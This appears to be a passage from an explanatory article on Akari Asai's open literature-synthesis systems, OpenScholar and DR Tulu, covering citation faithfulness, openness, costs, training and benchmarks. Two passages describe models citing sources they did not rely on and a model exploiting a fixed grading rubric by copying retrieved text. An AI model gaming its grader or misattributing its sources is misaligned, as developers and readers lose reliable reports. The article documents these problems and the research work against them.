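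In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

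This happened with 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and with 3% on a set based on web pages. These rates may be lower than the 57% for Command R+ because of the different models or stricter counting. Both studies measure reliance indirectly. They show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a source, which suggests that the model did not choose the source for its content, but they cannot show where the answer came from.

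OpenScholar's final step has a similar weakness, because it adds citations to sentences the model has already written. Wallat and colleagues consider such citations unfaithful by design. The citations may still be correct, and how the model arrived at a claim matters little to a reader who finds it in the cited source.

Whether an answer relied on its cited sources matters more to a reader who checks only a few citations and takes the rest as a sign that the answer came from the literature. A model that answers from memory and then looks for supporting sources may overlook one that contradicts the answer. Checking is also harder in law and medicine, where it can take an expert to tell whether a complex document supports a claim.

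Training a model to give correct answers does not solve this. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. The study could detect improvements of about 7 percentage points or more, and it found none that large in how faithfully the agents cited compared with the original model. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that developers will have to measure and reward faithful citation directly.

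## Openness: why Asai wants the models and data released

Alibaba lets anyone download its Qwen model. Other researchers had trained it further to make three search agents, so Khan and Bhuyan could compare those agents with the original model. Asai wants whole research systems to be available in this way. OpenScholar and its successor, DR Tulu, come close, but both teams started from models that outside companies had only partly released.

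### What "open" covers

An open-access paper is free for anyone to read, and an open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models that come with their training data and code, which other researchers need to replicate or study them. Few developers release both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A free demo doesn't meet any of these definitions, since a company can offer one without releasing the paper, model, data or code.

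*Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, 2024) announced the release of OpenScholar. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenScholar's successor.

| | OpenScholar-8B | DR Tulu-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text it searches | 45 million open-access papers, which anyone can download | The live web and Semantic Scholar's index of papers |
| Weights | Released | Released |
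| Code | Released | Released |
| Data for the team's own training | Released | Released |
| Training data of the original model | Not released (Meta's Llama 3.1) | Not released (Alibaba's Qwen3) |
| Public demo | Yes | Yes |

Asai calls OpenScholar "fully open", which is accurate for everything the team added. But Lambert lists Llama and Qwen as open-weight models only, so outsiders cannot trace a false statement back to the text Meta or Alibaba trained them on. DR Tulu is also harder to reproduce than OpenScholar because the web changes between runs.

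Olmo 3, a model with "full traceability back to training data", would have been a more open starting point for DR Tulu, but it came out just too late. Ai2's *Latest research* dates DR Tulu to November 18, 2025, and Olmo 3 to November 20. Asai's home page lists Olmo 3 under *Publications*.

### Asai's reasons

Asai told Scallan that the commitment to open research grew out of engineering internships. Asai liked working on products with millions of users, but wished "we could share more openly what we had discovered internally". That wish was part of why Asai decided to do a doctorate and stay in academia.

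Asai also argues that open work improves faster. In the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), Asai said that because OpenScholar is open-source, others are "already improving on our results". The DR Tulu team had a similar aim. It released the data, code and infrastructure needed to train a deep research agent because developers of such agents rarely do.

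A third reason is adaptation. Asai told Scallan that scientific work often requires a model to fit a local environment or a specialized field, and that prompting the best proprietary model often isn't enough. A laboratory that has the weights can train the model further on its own material.

Asai's older interest in equal access to information also leads to openness. Asai co-authored the paper on Pangea, a model for 39 languages. Its abstract presents the release of Pangea's data, code and weights as a way to promote "equity and accessibility".

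Lambert's list of reasons people support open models includes the political arguments that no small group should control powerful AI and that people should be free to use the technology as they like. Asai makes neither argument in the interview.

### Users and costs

More than 30,000 people have asked OpenScholar's demo nearly 90,000 questions, according to Times Higher Education. That is about three questions each, so few of them can have used it regularly. The count is also old, since the same figure appeared in the University of Chicago abstract in March 2025 and Asai repeated it in the 2026 interview. The team later used some of the demo users' questions to train DR Tulu.

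Times Higher Education reports that an OpenScholar literature review costs between 1 and 5 cents. In the 2024 announcement, Asai said OpenScholar-8B cost a hundredth as much as PaperQA2, which used GPT-4o at several stages. According to an article that Price excerpts, Hannaneh Hajishirzi, Asai's doctoral adviser, told the *Nature* podcast that OpenScholar costs a fraction of what GPT-5 with deep research does.

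Most of this saving comes from the models being small, and a company could also offer small models without releasing them. Openness helps because anyone can run the model, so no single company sets the price. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes "incredible cost-reductions" once an open model with a permissive license can do a task.

### How DR Tulu learns to search and cite

OpenScholar follows a fixed sequence of steps, while DR Tulu, a deep research agent with 8 billion parameters, chooses at each step whether to think, use a tool or write the answer. Its tools are Google search, a web page reader and a search of scientific papers, and it can use them up to ten times per question. Its answers link each claim to the snippet of text that supports it, whereas proprietary systems typically link to a whole page.

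The team trained it in two stages. In the first, GPT-5 wrote examples with reasoning, searches and a final answer. The team threw out examples in the wrong format and, for short questions with a known answer, those with the wrong answer, then trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the remaining 16,000.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A long report has no single correct answer to score it against. The team therefore used a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and had GPT-4.1-mini give the report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion:

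score = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric has two points that a report should cover, each weighted 1, and one fault weighted −1. A report that covers one point fully and the other partly, but has the fault, scores (1 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.25. Without the fault, it would score 0.75.

A model can learn to exploit a fixed rubric, for example by copying retrieved text word for word so that its citations match perfectly. The team therefore let the rubric change during training. GPT-4.1 wrote the first criteria from search results, then compared the model's latest reports and added criteria that separated the better ones from the worse, including penalties for tricks such as copying. The system dropped any added criterion on which every report scored the same. Updating the rubric raised the average benchmark score by up to 2 points compared with a fixed rubric.

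The training also directly rewarded citations that support their claims, but a run without that reward did about as well. Khan and Bhuyan want developers to reward models for relying on the source, which neither reward tests.

Qwen3-8B with the same search tools averaged 31.9 on the team's four benchmarks. Imitating GPT-5 raised this to 53.9 and reinforcement learning to 65.6, so about two-thirds of the gain came from imitating a closed model. Reinforcement learning depends on closed models much less. When Qwen3-8B replaced both GPT-4.1 models as grader and rubric writer, the average after 1,000 training steps was 58.3 instead of 59.6. Reinforcement learning without the GPT-5 examples also helped a great deal, but the result was worse than with even 5% of them.

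### DR Tulu against commercial systems

All four benchmarks require long answers. SQAv2 and ResearchQA test research synthesis. Ai2 developed SQAv2 from the computer science part of ScholarQABench. HealthBench covers health, and DeepResearchBench covers general subjects.

| System | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
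| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 69.8 | 38.0 | 74.3 | 46.3 | 57.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (open weights) | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |

Asai told Scallan that DR Tulu "matches or exceeds" systems such as OpenAI's. The averages across the four benchmarks support this, but DR Tulu beat OpenAI Deep Research only on SQAv2. On the other three, it averaged 58.0, against 60.0 for OpenAI Deep Research and 62.8 for GPT-5 with search. SQAv2 is the benchmark closest to DR Tulu's training, which used questions from OpenScholar's users and rewarded good citations. Tongyi DeepResearch and the other open agents did badly on SQAv2 partly because they cite nothing. The HealthBench and ResearchQA scores for OpenAI's systems are less certain because they come from samples of 100 questions.

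The difference in cost is much larger. On SQAv2, DR Tulu cost about $0.002 per question and OpenAI Deep Research cost $1.80. DR Tulu mostly used a free search of scientific papers here, so it would cost more on subjects that need paid web searches. The $0.002 also excludes training, which took 27,000 hours of processor time for the final reinforcement learning run alone.

Shao and colleagues also tested DR Tulu on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, which they wrote with medical experts. The systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini recovered more of the facts the experts had listed, but DR Tulu was competitive on the quality and use of evidence. The team had not trained DR Tulu for genetics, so the results show that it can work in an unfamiliar field. They do not settle whether, as Asai argues, a laboratory could do better by adapting an open model than by prompting a closed one.

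### The gap that remains

In the same interview, Asai said that "there remains a significant gap" between closed and open models, especially on long, difficult tasks. This is compatible with DR Tulu's results, because DR Tulu does one kind of job, writing a report based on at most ten tool calls, and the team compared it with the commercial systems of late 2025. A small model can catch up on a job like that while open models in general remain behind on longer ones. Interconnects describes the same pattern across the industry, with open models making known tasks cheap while the best closed models continue to make new ones possible.

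The best open-weight models now trail the best closed models by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight model on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the top model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap could be wider.

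Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, Barry reports a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity. Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months for long tasks, which means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can at any given time.

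A lag of a few months matters little to a scientist who wants a literature summary that open models can already write. It matters more for the long tasks Asai has in mind, because perhaps only the newest closed models can do them. These figures are all for open-weight models, and a model that meets Asai's fuller standard of openness may be further behind.

### From open to trustworthy

Openness lets outsiders look for errors, but it does not make an answer true or help readers who trust it without checking. Asai's 2024 announcement links to examples of OpenScholar's mistakes. In one, the system cites a paper it never retrieved, because the language model can still produce a citation from memory. Such a paper might not exist, and the demo shows the citation without a link. A careful reader can notice the missing link, and a developer with the code can try to fix the cause.

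Researchers can also test the parts of an open system separately. In *Out of Style* (2026), which Asai's *Publications* page summarizes, Cao, Asai and colleagues reworded questions and measured the effect on two retrievers and nine language models. Informal wording cut the retrievers' success at finding the right passages by up to 40%, and grammatical errors cut the share of matching answers by up to 39%. Systems with retrieval were more sensitive to wording than the same kind of model without it. A user who sees only a commercial product's final answer would struggle to tell whether the search or the writing had failed.

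The version of OpenScholar that experts liked best ran on GPT-4o, so it is not open in this way. Other researchers can reuse the retriever and datastore, but they cannot inspect GPT-4o, and they cannot repeat the evaluation if OpenAI withdraws the model.

Openness also limits which papers OpenScholar can use. Asai acknowledges that leaving out paywalled papers can "significantly degrade" answers in fields where such papers are common. A private company might be able to license those papers for its own search tool, but a publisher has less reason to let a university team give them away in a public download. Asai suggests that future systems could use paywalled papers without copying much of their text, while linking readers to the publisher.

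The clearest benefit of openness is that others can repeat the work. Min-Yen Kan, who warned against using tools like OpenScholar in place of primary sources, also told *Science* that publishing such open-source research is important "because it is replicable", according to Kan's page in *Open-source AI for science*. That is a reason to trust the research more than a company's unsupported claim, but only a replication can show whether others get the same results.

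Reuse is easier to find. According to Scallan's interview, two widely used software libraries, LlamaIndex and LangChain, have added Self-RAG. *Medea*, an AI agent that looks for new treatments in biological data, finds papers through Semantic Scholar and another index, screens them for relevance, and turns them into a report with a tool named OpenScholarReasoning. Its developers could combine a method for writing from the literature with their own search. Asai hopes for this kind of adaptation, although it does not test OpenScholar's published scores. DR Tulu has had a modest start by comparison. Its download page, Ai2's *DR Tulu 8B*, showed 852 downloads in a month.
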